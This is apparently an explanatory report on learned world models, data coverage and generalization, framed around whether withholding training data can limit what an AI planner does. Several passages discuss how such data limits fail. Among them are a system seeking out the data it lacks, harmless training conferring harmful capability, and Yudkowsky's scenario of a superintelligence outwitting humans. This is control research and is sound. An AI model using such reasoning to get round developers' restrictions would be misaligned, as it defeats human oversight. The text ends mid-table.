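Researchers prove that no method can do better than a certain limit by constructing several worlds that a planner cannot tell apart from the data and that call for different actions. No planner can be reliable in all of these worlds, but one may still do well in the world it is actually in.

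A model that favors simple patterns would probably guess that both crossings are open, and it would be right in an ordinary town. The two-town argument therefore proves only that the robot has no guarantee of reaching the Clinic. The missing guarantee is a serious problem for a company that needs reliable deliveries, but it is weak protection for a developer trying to keep the robot away from the Clinic.

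### Goals that the data never mention

Data coverage concerns situations and actions, not goals. This makes a difference to what a developer can achieve by withholding data.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a system that explores before it receives its goals. As it explores, it records the results of its actions but gets no rewards. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and has to plan using only the data it recorded.

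The method first learns how to reach each situation at each point in time as often as possible. It then picks among these learned routes at random, follows them, and logs what happens. It counts the results to produce a table, as the delivery robot does, and runs an ordinary planner on the table for each new goal.

Some situations are almost impossible to reach under any plan, so the log will contain little data about them however long the system explores. Jin and colleagues showed that the planner can ignore these situations because they add almost nothing to the value of any plan. For all the others, no plan reaches a situation and takes a given action there more than 2*SAH* times as often as the log does, where *S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of moves in a plan. For three-move plans in the delivery town, the limit is 144. It works like a coverage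 coefficient that holds for all plans at once.

The method needs on the order of *H*<sup>5</sup>*S*<sup>2</sup>*A*/*ε*<sup>2</sup> rounds of exploration. With high probability, the system can then plan for any number of goals without collecting more data, and each plan's value is within *ε* of the best possible. Jin and colleagues also proved that any method with this guarantee needs at least about *H*<sup>2</sup>*S*<sup>2</sup>*A*/*ε*<sup>2</sup> rounds. If the system knows its one goal in advance, about *H*<sup>2</sup>*SA*/*ε*<sup>2</sup> are enough. Preparing for every possible goal multiplies the data needed by roughly the number of situations, which is six in the delivery town.

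Later work reached the same kind of guarantee in other ways. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents an algorithm that reduces the error in the predicted value of every plan under every reward function. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) replaces tables with models that apply what they learn in one situation to others with similar features.

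Withholding data about particular goals does not stop a planner from reaching them, as long as the remaining data cover how the world works. The delivery robot's log contains only moves and no deliveries, but the robot can still make all 30 trips. To stop it from making a particular trip, a developer has to remove the moves that the trip depends on.

Withholding data can block one goal and allow another only if the two goals depend on different facts about the world. For example, the only moves that lead to the Clinic are north from the Market and east from the School. If the developer deletes the 20 entries for those moves and the planner leaves out untried moves, the robot can no longer plan a trip to the Clinic, but it can still plan the other 25 trips. Deleting data can't make the robot deliver lunches to the School but not stolen goods, because both deliveries use the same rows of the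 table.

### Many tasks in one world

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares planning with imitation for robots that do many tasks in the same environment. In the analysis, the tasks share dynamics (what follows from each action) but have different rewards. The planner explores, estimates the dynamics and plans for each task. The imitation learner sees an expert perform some of the tasks and copies the expert's actions. Both get *K* rounds of training.

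It follows from Jin and colleagues' theorem that the planner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K* on every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, by contrast, there are cases where the average loss is at least proportional to *HSM*/*K*, where *M* is the number of tasks. This lower bound is capped at a value proportional to *H*.

Each move the planner records gives it information about the world that all the tasks share, while each expert action applies to only one task. If 1,000 demonstrations are spread evenly across 100 tasks, each task gets ten, so a task with 50 possible starting situations has no demonstration for most of them. The proof uses cases where every action is equally likely to be right in a situation that no demonstration covers, so the learner can only guess.

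One limit of this result is that the planner's loss falls more slowly with *K* than the imitator's, so imitation needs less data when there are few tasks. According to the formulas, planning is better once the number of tasks exceeds roughly *H*<sup>4</sup>*SA*/*ε*. For three-move plans in the delivery town and a loss of 0.3, that is about 6,500 tasks. The town has six destinations, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer planning there.

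Second, the planner has to judge how well a predicted outcome meets the goal. If it had to learn the rewards for each task separately, it would need as much data as the imitation learner. Zhang and colleagues' robot system avoids this by using a vision-language model, a general model that takes in images and text, to check whether the predicted video shows the task done.

The delivery robot can recognize a destination because every corner has its own label in the table. To deliver to the shop with the shortest line, it would also need to know what a line looks like. A developer might therefore limit a planner's goals by withholding the data it needs to recognize success, unless a general model is available to supply that information.

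Zhang and colleagues also analyzed a setting where both learners must learn the rewards or the right actions from examples and apply them to new tasks through shared features. Planning also transferred to new tasks in this setting. In some cases, however, the best action changed so often from task to task that no imitation policy of limited complexity could represent it, even with unlimited data. The planner could keep a simple description of the world and the rewards, and compute the best action when needed.

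### Whether a system can do without a world model

These results concern systems that plan with an explicit model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behavior does not require such a model, because a system can respond directly to the world, which he called its own best model. If he was right, a system trained only to act might become competent at many tasks without learning how the world works, and limits on its world model would not limit its behavior.

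*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any system good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its world. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of situations and at least two possible actions, that the agent can always see which situation it is in and can get from any situation to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change.

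A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a goal might be to reach one place and then take a certain action there. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of achieving the goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to recover the world model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often the crossing north of the Bakery is open, but can only watch which goals the robot pursues. She asks it to try the crossing ten times and to choose between two goals with its first move. Moving east commits it to getting across at most *k* times, and moving north commits it to getting across more than *k* times.

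If the crossing is open half the time, "more than *k*" is the better bet for *k* up to 4, and "at most *k*" is better from 5 upward. A competent robot switches bets at 5, so we can infer from the switch that the crossing is open about half the time. If the crossing were open 90% of the time, the robot would switch at 9.

The experimenter can repeat this for every situation, action and outcome. If *P* is a true probability and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

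$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the Bakery crossing, with goals of depth 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true probability. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but does so on goals of depth 10,001, the estimate is within about 0.02. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. But an agent may know little about rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, depth 101 and *δ* = 0.1 allow an error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent need not know that the event can happen.

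The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which pursue only goals that they can achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect myopic agent reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely. For example, if all actions had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whatever the probabilities were. Some people propose limiting agents to such a short horizon as a safety measure, but the theorem would then no longer show that the agent must understand its world.

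The team tested the method on a simulated world with 20 situations and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, ten agents for each amount of data, and then reconstructed the world's probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals up to depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents with the least data and 0.066 for those with the most. With goals up to depth 600, these errors fell to 0.155 and 0.031. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's definition of competence, but the method still worked well.

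The agents in this experiment built an explicit model from the data and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model when one exists. The claim that an agent trained only to act must also contain a model depends on the proof.

Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If the world is too complex or the data too limited for that, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks. The agent would have to keep learning as it acts, at a rate that depends on how fast it can interact with the world. Some of the group had proved earlier that adapting to changes in the environment requires a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

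This strongly supports the idea that what a system knows limits what it can do, even if it has no separate planner. But the proof requires competence at only a small set of simple either-or goals, and the model needed for those goals would in principle support planning for any other goal. Training a system only on harmless tasks could therefore give it the knowledge it needs for harmful ones, as long as both kinds of task take place in the same world.

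The theorem also does not cover worlds that the agent can see only in part, which include most real ones, and it does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. It does not restrict where the knowledge comes from, either. If the delivery robot reliably reaches the Clinic and can pursue long goals there, its behavior must contain accurate information about the eastern streets, but that information could come from the log or from a correct guess based on the western streets.

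## What happens when planners leave their training data

The proofs do not show how accurate a real model's predictions are outside its training data. Researchers measure this by keeping the search method fixed, training a world model on one set of recorded runs, and testing the planner on tasks that differ from those runs in known ways.

### Familiar elements in new combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a set of such tests. In one training task, Push-T, an agent on a flat surface pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. Every training run shows an expert doing this. The matching test, Avoid-T, asks the agent to move to a corner of the surface without touching the block. This requires only movement across open space, which is common in the Push-T runs. Using LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images of the runs and the actions taken,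 the agent succeeded in 85% of Push-T trials but only 27% of Avoid-T trials.

The planner was the same both times. It draws 300 action sequences at random, uses the model to predict where each one ends, and keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal. It then draws 300 more that resemble those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds in total, so it considers 9,000 candidates for each plan. The agent carries out all 25 steps of the plan and may then plan once more.

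This comparison is evidence about generalization only if nothing in Avoid-T is new except the combinations. Nam and colleagues therefore checked the agent's position, the block's position, the block's angle and the action separately, running three checks on each.

- The range check tests whether the values in the new task lie between the smallest and largest values in the training runs. It skips angles, since a circle has no smallest or largest value.
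- The distance check measures how far each value lies from the training average, allowing for how much the training values normally spread. At least 95% of the new values must lie closer than the 99th percentile of the training values.
- The density check estimates how many training values lie near each new one. At least 95% of the new values must lie in places denser than the sparsest 1% of the training data. This catches a value that sits in an empty gap in the middle of the training range.

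Every element passed in all eight test tasks, but the combinations are rare in training. A Push-T expert far from the block almost always moves toward it, while Avoid-T requires other movements from the same places. Correct prediction for new combinations of familiar elements is called *compositional generalization*.

The other training tasks are moving between rooms through a narrow gap (TwoRoom), inserting a peg into a slot with a robot arm (Insert-Peg), and picking up and placing a cube (Cube). Each has one test in free space, where the agent moves without handling an object. Three of the four also have contact tests. In Stack-T the agent must turn the block so that it forms a plus sign with the target, and in Push-T Antigoal it must push the block away from the target. Extract-Peg requires pulling the peg out of the slot, and Cube-Diagonal requires gripping the cube by opposite edges.

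The table gives success rates in percent. The models in the first three columns work from images. The model in the last column receives the exact positions and angles from the simulator, so comparing it with the others separates errors in reading the image from errors in predicting what happens next.

| Task | Kind | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
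| TwoRoom | training | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TwoRoom Route | free space | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Push-T | training | 85 | 85 | 74 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | free space | 27 | 85 | 11 | 100 |
| Stack-T | contact | 46 | 32 | 41 | 71 |
| Push-T Antigoal | contact | 57 | 51 | 42 | 81 |
| Insert-Peg | training | 27 | 70 | 35 | 74 |
| Avoid-Peg | free space | 28 | 74 | 37 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg | contact | 6 | 24 | 11 | 17 |
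| Cube | training | 31 | 73 | 60 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop | free space | 7 | 75 | 89 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | contact | 27 | 52 | 55 | 19 |

Given the true state, the model succeeded at least as often in free space as on the training task, but less often in every contact test. Two other models given the true state showed the same pattern.

Prediction errors rose much more steeply. For two of the three true-state models, the error over five steps in contact tests was between 13 and about 1,000 times the error on the training task. The third model's error often grew by a smaller factor, and on Cube-Diagonal it fell by 42%. But on the ordinary Cube task its error was already about 1,000 times that of the other two, and on Cube-Diagonal all three had roughly the same error.

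These ratios overstate the practical damage, because the errors started tiny. On Stack-T, the error of the model in the table rose 476-fold while its success rate fell from 93% to 71%. On Cube-Hop, its error rose 14-fold and its success rate tripled. Nam and colleagues point out that many paths lead to a goal in open space, and the planner needs to find only one. Fewer paths work when the task involves contact. The higher success rate on Cube-Hop also reflects an easier task, since the arm no longer has to move the cube.

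The Avoid-T row is the most instructive for a developer who hopes to limit a planner by its data. The true-state model learned from the same Push-T runs as LeWorldModel and succeeded every time, so the runs contained the information the task requires. LeWorldModel failed to extract that information from the images, but the Sensorimotor World Model, whose training also included inferring which action came between two successive images, did extract it. A developer who tested only LeWorldModel would have wrongly concluded that a planner cannot learn to avoid a block from data on pushing one.

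The contact results are better evidence that training data limits planners, but the limit is not absolute. Two models still completed Stack-T or Push-T Antigoal in more than half of trials, and the true-state model completed Push-T Antigoal in 81% of trials.

### Predicting the expert's habit

Expert runs leave out the moves an expert never makes, which is a weakness in training data for a planner. Suppose a courier always drives east from the Depot, and the log contains only the courier's trips. A model that predicts "Bakery" for every move from the Depot, including north, makes no errors on this log. The delivery robot's counting table would have no entry for moving north, but a neural network would still predict a result.

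Nam and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an expert always takes the same action in the same situation, a model can match the expert's runs perfectly without using the action at all. If actions make some difference, such a model must be wrong about at least one combination of a familiar situation and a familiar action.

To see whether trained models take the shortcut of predicting from what the expert usually did, researchers held the situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal representation of the prediction changed. For Push-T, the alternatives were eight directions of movement and standing still. The representation changed less, though it still changed, in situations where the expert's goal left it little choice, such as when it normally heads for the block or for the gap between the rooms.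 Low sensitivity to the action does not prove that a prediction is wrong, but the model seems to rely partly on the expert's usual behavior. That is a serious fault in a planner's model, because the planner cannot compare actions well if their predicted results look alike.

The same fault appears in larger models. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and held out ten more for testing. The full set of runs totals 427 hours of video. They found that the model can fail in three ways. It may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one, so every later prediction is about the wrong maze. It may predict a plausible future that hardly depends on the action. Its long predictions may also drift into impossible events, such as a lost ball jumping back into play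 in Pong.

All three were most common where data were sparse, and signals from the model's own calculations gave warning of them. One signal measures how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and back. Another measures how much repeated predictions of the same step vary with different random noise. The third measures how much a prediction keeps changing while the model refines it. Each signal had a correlation of about 0.80 with the size of the actual error across 9,000 sequences the model had not seen. Those sequences came from the 200 training tasks, so the figure does not show how reliable the warnings are on new tasks.

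Rebalancing the data helped. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the video frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang continued training with equal time for each task, predictions became more accurate and more sensitive to the action, without any new data.

### How little data it takes to fill a gap

On the ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang measured planning on a scale from 0 to 1. Random actions scored 0.118, and planning with the rebalanced model scored 0.276 before it had seen any data on these tasks. They then collected 50 runs per task in different ways and trained the model further:

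| Source of the 50 runs per task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model expected to fail | 0.325 |
| Expert or human play | 0.362 |
| All sources together | 0.390 |

The planner did worse with added data from random actions than with no new data, probably because random actions rarely reach the situations that matter for the goal. Each score averages only three trials per task, so the small differences may be noise, but the ordering of the scores fits the theory of coverage.

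The third row matters for control because a system can use the signals that reveal a gap in its data to decide where to go to fill it, much as R-MAX does with untried moves. In this experiment, 50 runs recovered about 90% of the score achieved with expert data. A gap in the training data therefore offers little protection if the system can act in the missing environment and continue training.

A planner may not need data from a new task to perceive it accurately. Hansen and Wang compared their image-processing component with ready-made ones that other developers had trained on far more pictures and video. Their own component reproduced images from the new tasks badly until they trained it further, while the best ready-made one reproduced them as well as it did images from the familiar tasks.

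### Changes that should not matter

AnyGoal keeps every element familiar. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for research on world models, instead made slight changes to single elements of Push-T. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 51% to 6% with a new background color, 12% with a new agent color, and 20% with a different block size. LeWorldModel scored 94% in the platform's main comparison, so the conditions here were evidently harder even without the changes. But another model, PLDM, did as well with a new agent shape as with the old one.

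A new background color doesn't change how the block moves, so these failures are not evidence that the model hadn't learned how pushing works. A better image-processing component might prevent them.

Maes and colleagues also compared the model's prediction errors in successful and failed plans, using 256 runs in each of four settings that ranged from the training runs to random behavior in an altered scene. The errors overlapped so much that they were a poor guide to which plans would succeed. This limits the use of the warning signals that Hansen and Wang found, because those signals track prediction error.

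### Earlier results with MuZero

Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 500 levels in each of 16 video games and tested it on new levels, which follow the same rules but arrange the walls, enemies and rewards differently. MuZero scored 0.50 out of a possible 1, while a similar program without a model or search scored 0.36. A program that learned a model but did not use it to choose moves scored 0.45, so planning with the model accounted for about a third of the gain. Also training the model to predict its own later internal states raised MuZero's score to 0.64. Extra objectives like this one hardly helped when the program had trained on only ten levels.

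MuZero did far worse on new tasks. After training on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, it succeeded at those tasks 97.6% of the time and at unfamiliar ones 26.5% of the time. After training on 45 tasks, the figures were 77.2% and 17.7%. One suggested reason is that the training runs covered only what was useful for the training tasks. Another is that the program was not told the new goal, so part of the failure has nothing to do with its knowledge of the world. Further training on the new tasks raised success on them to 94.1% and 76.7%, respectively.

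He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the model that MuZero learns in three small environments, which were balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. From many positions, they had the model evaluate every possible sequence of four moves, or eight for the pole. The less likely MuZero was to play a sequence, the larger the model's error in predicting its reward. When they removed the learned preferences that steer MuZero's search toward the moves it usually plays, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout.

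So MuZero's search works partly because it stays near the data. The learned preferences do roughly the same job as the penalty in pessimistic planning, although nobody designed them for it. They also limit improvement, because the search will not find an unfamiliar but better way of playing if the model misjudges it. He and colleagues cite *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), which found that in most domains searching during play added little beyond the moves the network already preferred. MuZero's gains from longer thinking in Go are an exception.

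A later paper, *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examined whether planning works better than other methods when the data are poor. It tested planning with a learned model against five methods that learn a policy directly, using 23 datasets from simulated navigation. Planning did best in maze layouts that were not in the training data. Reversing the sign of the planner's cost was enough to make the agent avoid a place instead of reaching it.

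One of their tests comes close to what a developer withholding data would do. The agent had to cross from one room to another, and the team removed every recorded path that went through the door. Success with planning fell from 80% to 34%, and four of the other methods fell from 86–96% to 8–26%. The fifth, HILP, succeeded every time with or without those paths. It learns a map in which the distance between two situations reflects how many steps separate them, then moves in the direction of the goal. Judged by the other five methods alone, removing the paths would have looked like an effective barrier.

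Changing the planner can also help a system handle new tasks. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) limited the planner to the parts of a situation relevant to its current intention, which improved results on tasks outside the training set. He also found that planners that generate their own intermediate targets often pursue impossible ones, and that adding a component to reject those targets improved performance.

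### Coverage of local mechanisms

The true-state model succeeded at Avoid-T even though that task's combinations of agent, block and movement are rare in the Push-T runs, so coverage of whole situations does not explain its success. The runs do cover how a movement changes the agent's position, which the block does not affect while the agent is away from it. The useful unit of coverage is therefore the *local mechanism*, meaning the rule by which one part of a situation changes, together with only the inputs that the rule uses.

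Suppose the delivery robot carries its parcel in a cooler that it can switch on or off at each step. With four moves and two switch settings, it has eight actions. The parcel can have any of five temperatures, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 situations and 30 × 8 = 240 combinations of situation and action. Filling in a table of whole situations requires trying all 240 combinations.

The robot's next corner depends only on its current corner and the move, which makes 24 pairs. The parcel's next temperature depends only on its current temperature and the switch, which makes ten. Each log entry covers one pair of each kind, so 24 well-chosen entries can cover both rules, though they are only a tenth of the 240 combinations. With one table for each rule, the planner can plan a trip to the Clinic with a colder parcel than the robot has ever carried there.

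Nam and colleagues state the condition in general form. Let *u<sub>k</sub>* be the inputs that affect part *k* of the situation. The whole combination may be new as long as, for every part,

$$\mathcal{U}_k^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{U}_k^{\text{train}}$$

where the two sets contain the values of *u<sub>k</sub>* that occur in the test and in training. If the model's error for each rule is at most *ε<sub>k</sub>* on its training inputs, the error for the whole next situation is at most the square root of the sum of the squared *ε<sub>k</sub>*. With errors of 0.03 for the corner and 0.04 for the temperature, it is at most 0.05. This is the error for one step, and errors still add up over a plan as the simulation lemma describes.

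Rules can also change between regimes, such as moving freely and touching an object, and the condition must hold in each regime. Suppose the cooler draws so much power that the robot sometimes stalls when the cooler is on. The robot's next corner then also depends on the switch, so there are 48 combinations to cover instead of 24. If the log has no examples of the cooler being on at the School, it contains no information about stalling there. Contact tasks have this problem to a greater degree. When an agent pushes a block, the block's next position depends on the positions of the block and the agent, the block's orientation and the agent's movement. The local mechanism then depends on nearly the whole situation, so the planner can handle few combinations that are missing from the log.

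The condition assumes that the model has learned the right rules, but expert runs may not make that possible. If the robot's driver always switched the cooler on when going east and off otherwise, the log would fit a rule that the robot goes east whenever the cooler is on. The data could not rule out that rule even though the log would contain every pair of corner and move, and the model might mispredict a trip north with the cooler on. Nam and colleagues present their result as one sufficient condition and leave open when a system can learn the correct rules from recorded runs.

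The idea predates their tests. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, recombined independent parts of recorded runs into new, valid training examples. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, then calculated how much data such structure saves. Apart from constants and accuracy terms, a model of whole situations needs |*S*|²|*A*| samples, where |*S*| is the number of situations and |*A*| the number of actions. If the world splits into *k* equal and independent rules, the number is about *k*²(|*S*|²|*A*|)<sup>1/*k*</sup>. For the robot with the cooler, that is 7,200 samples against about 340. The structure has to be known beforehand. In the robot's case, somebody set up the learning procedure to keep two tables.

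The saving does not automatically carry over to a system that learns which action to take without planning. Two balls far apart on a pool table move independently for the moment, but the best shot depends on where they will later collide. A learned policy has to account for all the positions at once, while a planner can apply the simple rules repeatedly until the balls meet. The 2022 study therefore used its model to generate new examples for training a policy, which then solved a robot task that standard methods could not.

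This gives the planner more credit than the five-step argument does. The learning procedure supplies rules for the parts, and the search combines them into plans that no recorded run contains. It also changes what a developer would have to remove to prevent a behavior. Deleting every entry with a cold parcel at the Clinic does not prevent cold deliveries there if the log still shows how the robot moves and how the cooler works. Deleting every entry with a cold parcel at any location removes an input of the temperature rule, so the model cannot make predictions about cold parcels unless it extends the pattern from warmer ones.

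## How much a model can infer beyond what it was shown

Training data can limit a planner only if its world model makes no correct predictions beyond those data. In the experiments with pushed blocks and robot arms, models often predicted correctly when familiar elements appeared in new combinations. Inferring an element that the data never contained, such as a law of physics or the state of a street that nobody logged, is harder. Whether a model can do it depends first on what kind of knowledge is missing.

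### Contingent and derivable knowledge

The French word for dog is "chien". French speakers could have settled on a different word, so someone who knew everything about dogs but had never come across French or a related language could not work out the word. Vocabulary is an example of *contingent knowledge*, facts that could have been otherwise and that a learner has to observe or be told.

By contrast, anyone who knows what a prime number is can work out that there is no largest one. If you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of them, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. A theorem like this is *derivable knowledge*, which a learner can work out from what it already knows. Even if a developer removed every text that states the theorem from the training data, a capable model could still prove it.

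In practice, the line between contingent facts and derivable knowledge is blurred. A learner can infer a contingent fact if it has seen enough related facts. For example, someone who knew the Latin word for dog, "canis", might guess the Italian word, "cane", because Italian developed from Latin in fairly regular ways. Derivable knowledge can also be out of reach. The best opening move in chess follows from the rules, but nobody has had enough computing power to find it.

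### Solomonoff's bound

In 1978 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proved a limit on how many errors an ideal learner makes. The learner predicts with the weighted mixture of environments that Hutter later built into AIXI. Suppose the environment produces a sequence of zeros and ones. At step *t*, let *μ<sub>t</sub>* be the true probability that the next digit is a one, given everything so far, and *ξ<sub>t</sub>* the learner's estimate. Then

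$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment's probabilities. The left side is the learner's expected squared error, added up over all time.

The mixture includes the true environment with weight 2<sup>−*K(μ)*</sup>, so it gives every sequence at least that fraction of the sequence's true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is therefore at most *K(μ)* ln 2, however long the sequence gets. This logarithm is a sum of one term per step, and each term is on average at least twice the squared error at that step.

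If the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the learner's expected total squared error is at most about 347. An estimate off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the learner makes at most about 34,700 errors of that size or larger, even if it predicts forever.

The two kinds of knowledge affect the bound differently. Suppose a language assigns each of 1,000 objects a word picked at random from 1,024 possibilities. Describing the choices takes about 10 bits per object, or 10,000 bits, and a learner has to get those bits from somewhere. A theorem adds nothing to *K(μ)*, because a program that contains the axioms already determines the theorem. If the world can be described by a few short laws plus some contingent detail, an ideal learner could predict most of it after seeing very little. This matters to anyone who hopes to limit a system by limiting its data.

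But the bound does not determine when the errors happen. The learner could predict every street in the west of the delivery town correctly for years and still be wrong about the first crossing it reaches in the east. The two towns that fit the same incomplete log have descriptions of nearly the same length, so even an ideal learner has little basis for choosing between them until it sees a crossing.

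Nobody can build this learner, either. To calculate the weights exactly, it would have to know whether each program will eventually produce the observed sequence, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide questions of this kind. Running more programs for longer improves the approximation, but there is no way to tell how close it is. Some very short programs also take far too long to run. So the bound shows how much evidence an ideal learner needs, which may be far less than a trained network needs.

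### Relativity from a falling apple

In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagined a civilization of extremely intelligent people who slowly receive images from another universe, work out its laws, and eventually outwit its inhabitants. The people stand for a superintelligent AI and the inhabitants for us. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI, connected to a webcam, would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

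In *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023), a physicist who writes as titotal argued that three frames of a falling apple would not be enough. The frames give at most the apple's acceleration, and many laws predict the same three positions. General relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, is also far more complicated than a rule that apples speed up at a constant rate, so a reasoner who favors simple explanations would have no reason to choose it.

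The numbers support titotal's argument. Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam contain about 22 million bits, far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations, but nearly all of them describe the apple's skin, the light and the background. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimeters farther between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Einstein's and Newton's predictions for that extra distance differ by less than a tenth of the width of an atom.

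Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than it first appears, though, because he said only that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses. Making such a list takes computation but no data. The delivery robot could list all 1,024 possible versions of the eastern district without leaving the Depot, but it could not choose a route until it knew which versions were likely. The list does help show what to look at next. Einstein's theory predicted how much the sun bends starlight, and astronomers checked the prediction during a single eclipse in 1919. A system that can make its own observations may therefore need only a few well-chosen ones to narrow the list, while a system that cannot still has the whole list to consider.

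### Language models trained on old text

One way to measure what real models infer is to train them only on text written before some date, then test them on what people discovered later. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) describes talkie-1930, the largest such model its makers knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose the cutoff because works that old are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount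 of computation.

The twin did better on standard tests, partly because many questions are about things that did not exist in 1930. Removing those questions cut the gap roughly in half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects.

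Their most direct test of inference used Python, a programming language from 1991. They gave models trained on the old text a few Python functions as examples, then asked for new ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, which includes a lot of code. Every correct answer from the old-text models was either a simple one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

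Python's notation is arbitrary, so a model can't derive it by reasoning alone, but the examples in the prompt supplied some of it. Most of what the model had to add could be derived, such as the fact that subtraction undoes addition. The model may have failed on longer programs because the examples showed too little of the language, or because it reasoned too poorly to use them. Weak reasoning is probably part of the explanation, since larger models trained on old text did steadily better, though the improvement was slow.

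Later facts also got into the training data. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie-1930 named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed several of his laws, some with the wrong dates. A leak like this can make a model look better at inference than it is. Filters that use more complicated criteria may also leak, since a date is one of the simplest criteria to filter by.

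Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to prevent leaks. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. The team removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes, because scans of old books often include modern additions. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 had produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

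Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern knowledge, because the example conversations usually come from living people or modern AI systems. TypewriterLM's example answers could use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Keeping modern knowledge out of the questions was harder. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the first thousand, and people then checked them for later knowledge.

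To test whether the cutoff held, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 were to their model. Surprise rose for events after 1913, but stayed fairly level for a modern model. Levine and colleagues had found a similar rise for talkie-1930 using nearly 5,000 events. This is good evidence that most later history is missing from these models, but it cannot rule out individual leaks like the Roosevelt answer.

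In September 2026 *Nature* reported on several of these projects. *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarized the report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Levine's team found that their model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because old documents carry wrong dates and digitization mixes in later material.

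The report also covered Machina Mirabilis, a project in which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of experiments that physicists of the time could not explain, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator who cannot tell whether the force on their feet comes from gravity or acceleration. On the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics texts.

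Leaks are a problem here as well. In the description of one of the project's models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the user mhla notes that the standard version had learned from some text written after 1900. That is why a separate version exists that leaves out this text.

The failures are weaker evidence about the limits of old text than they seem. Luo and colleagues gave several models two sets of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

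| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
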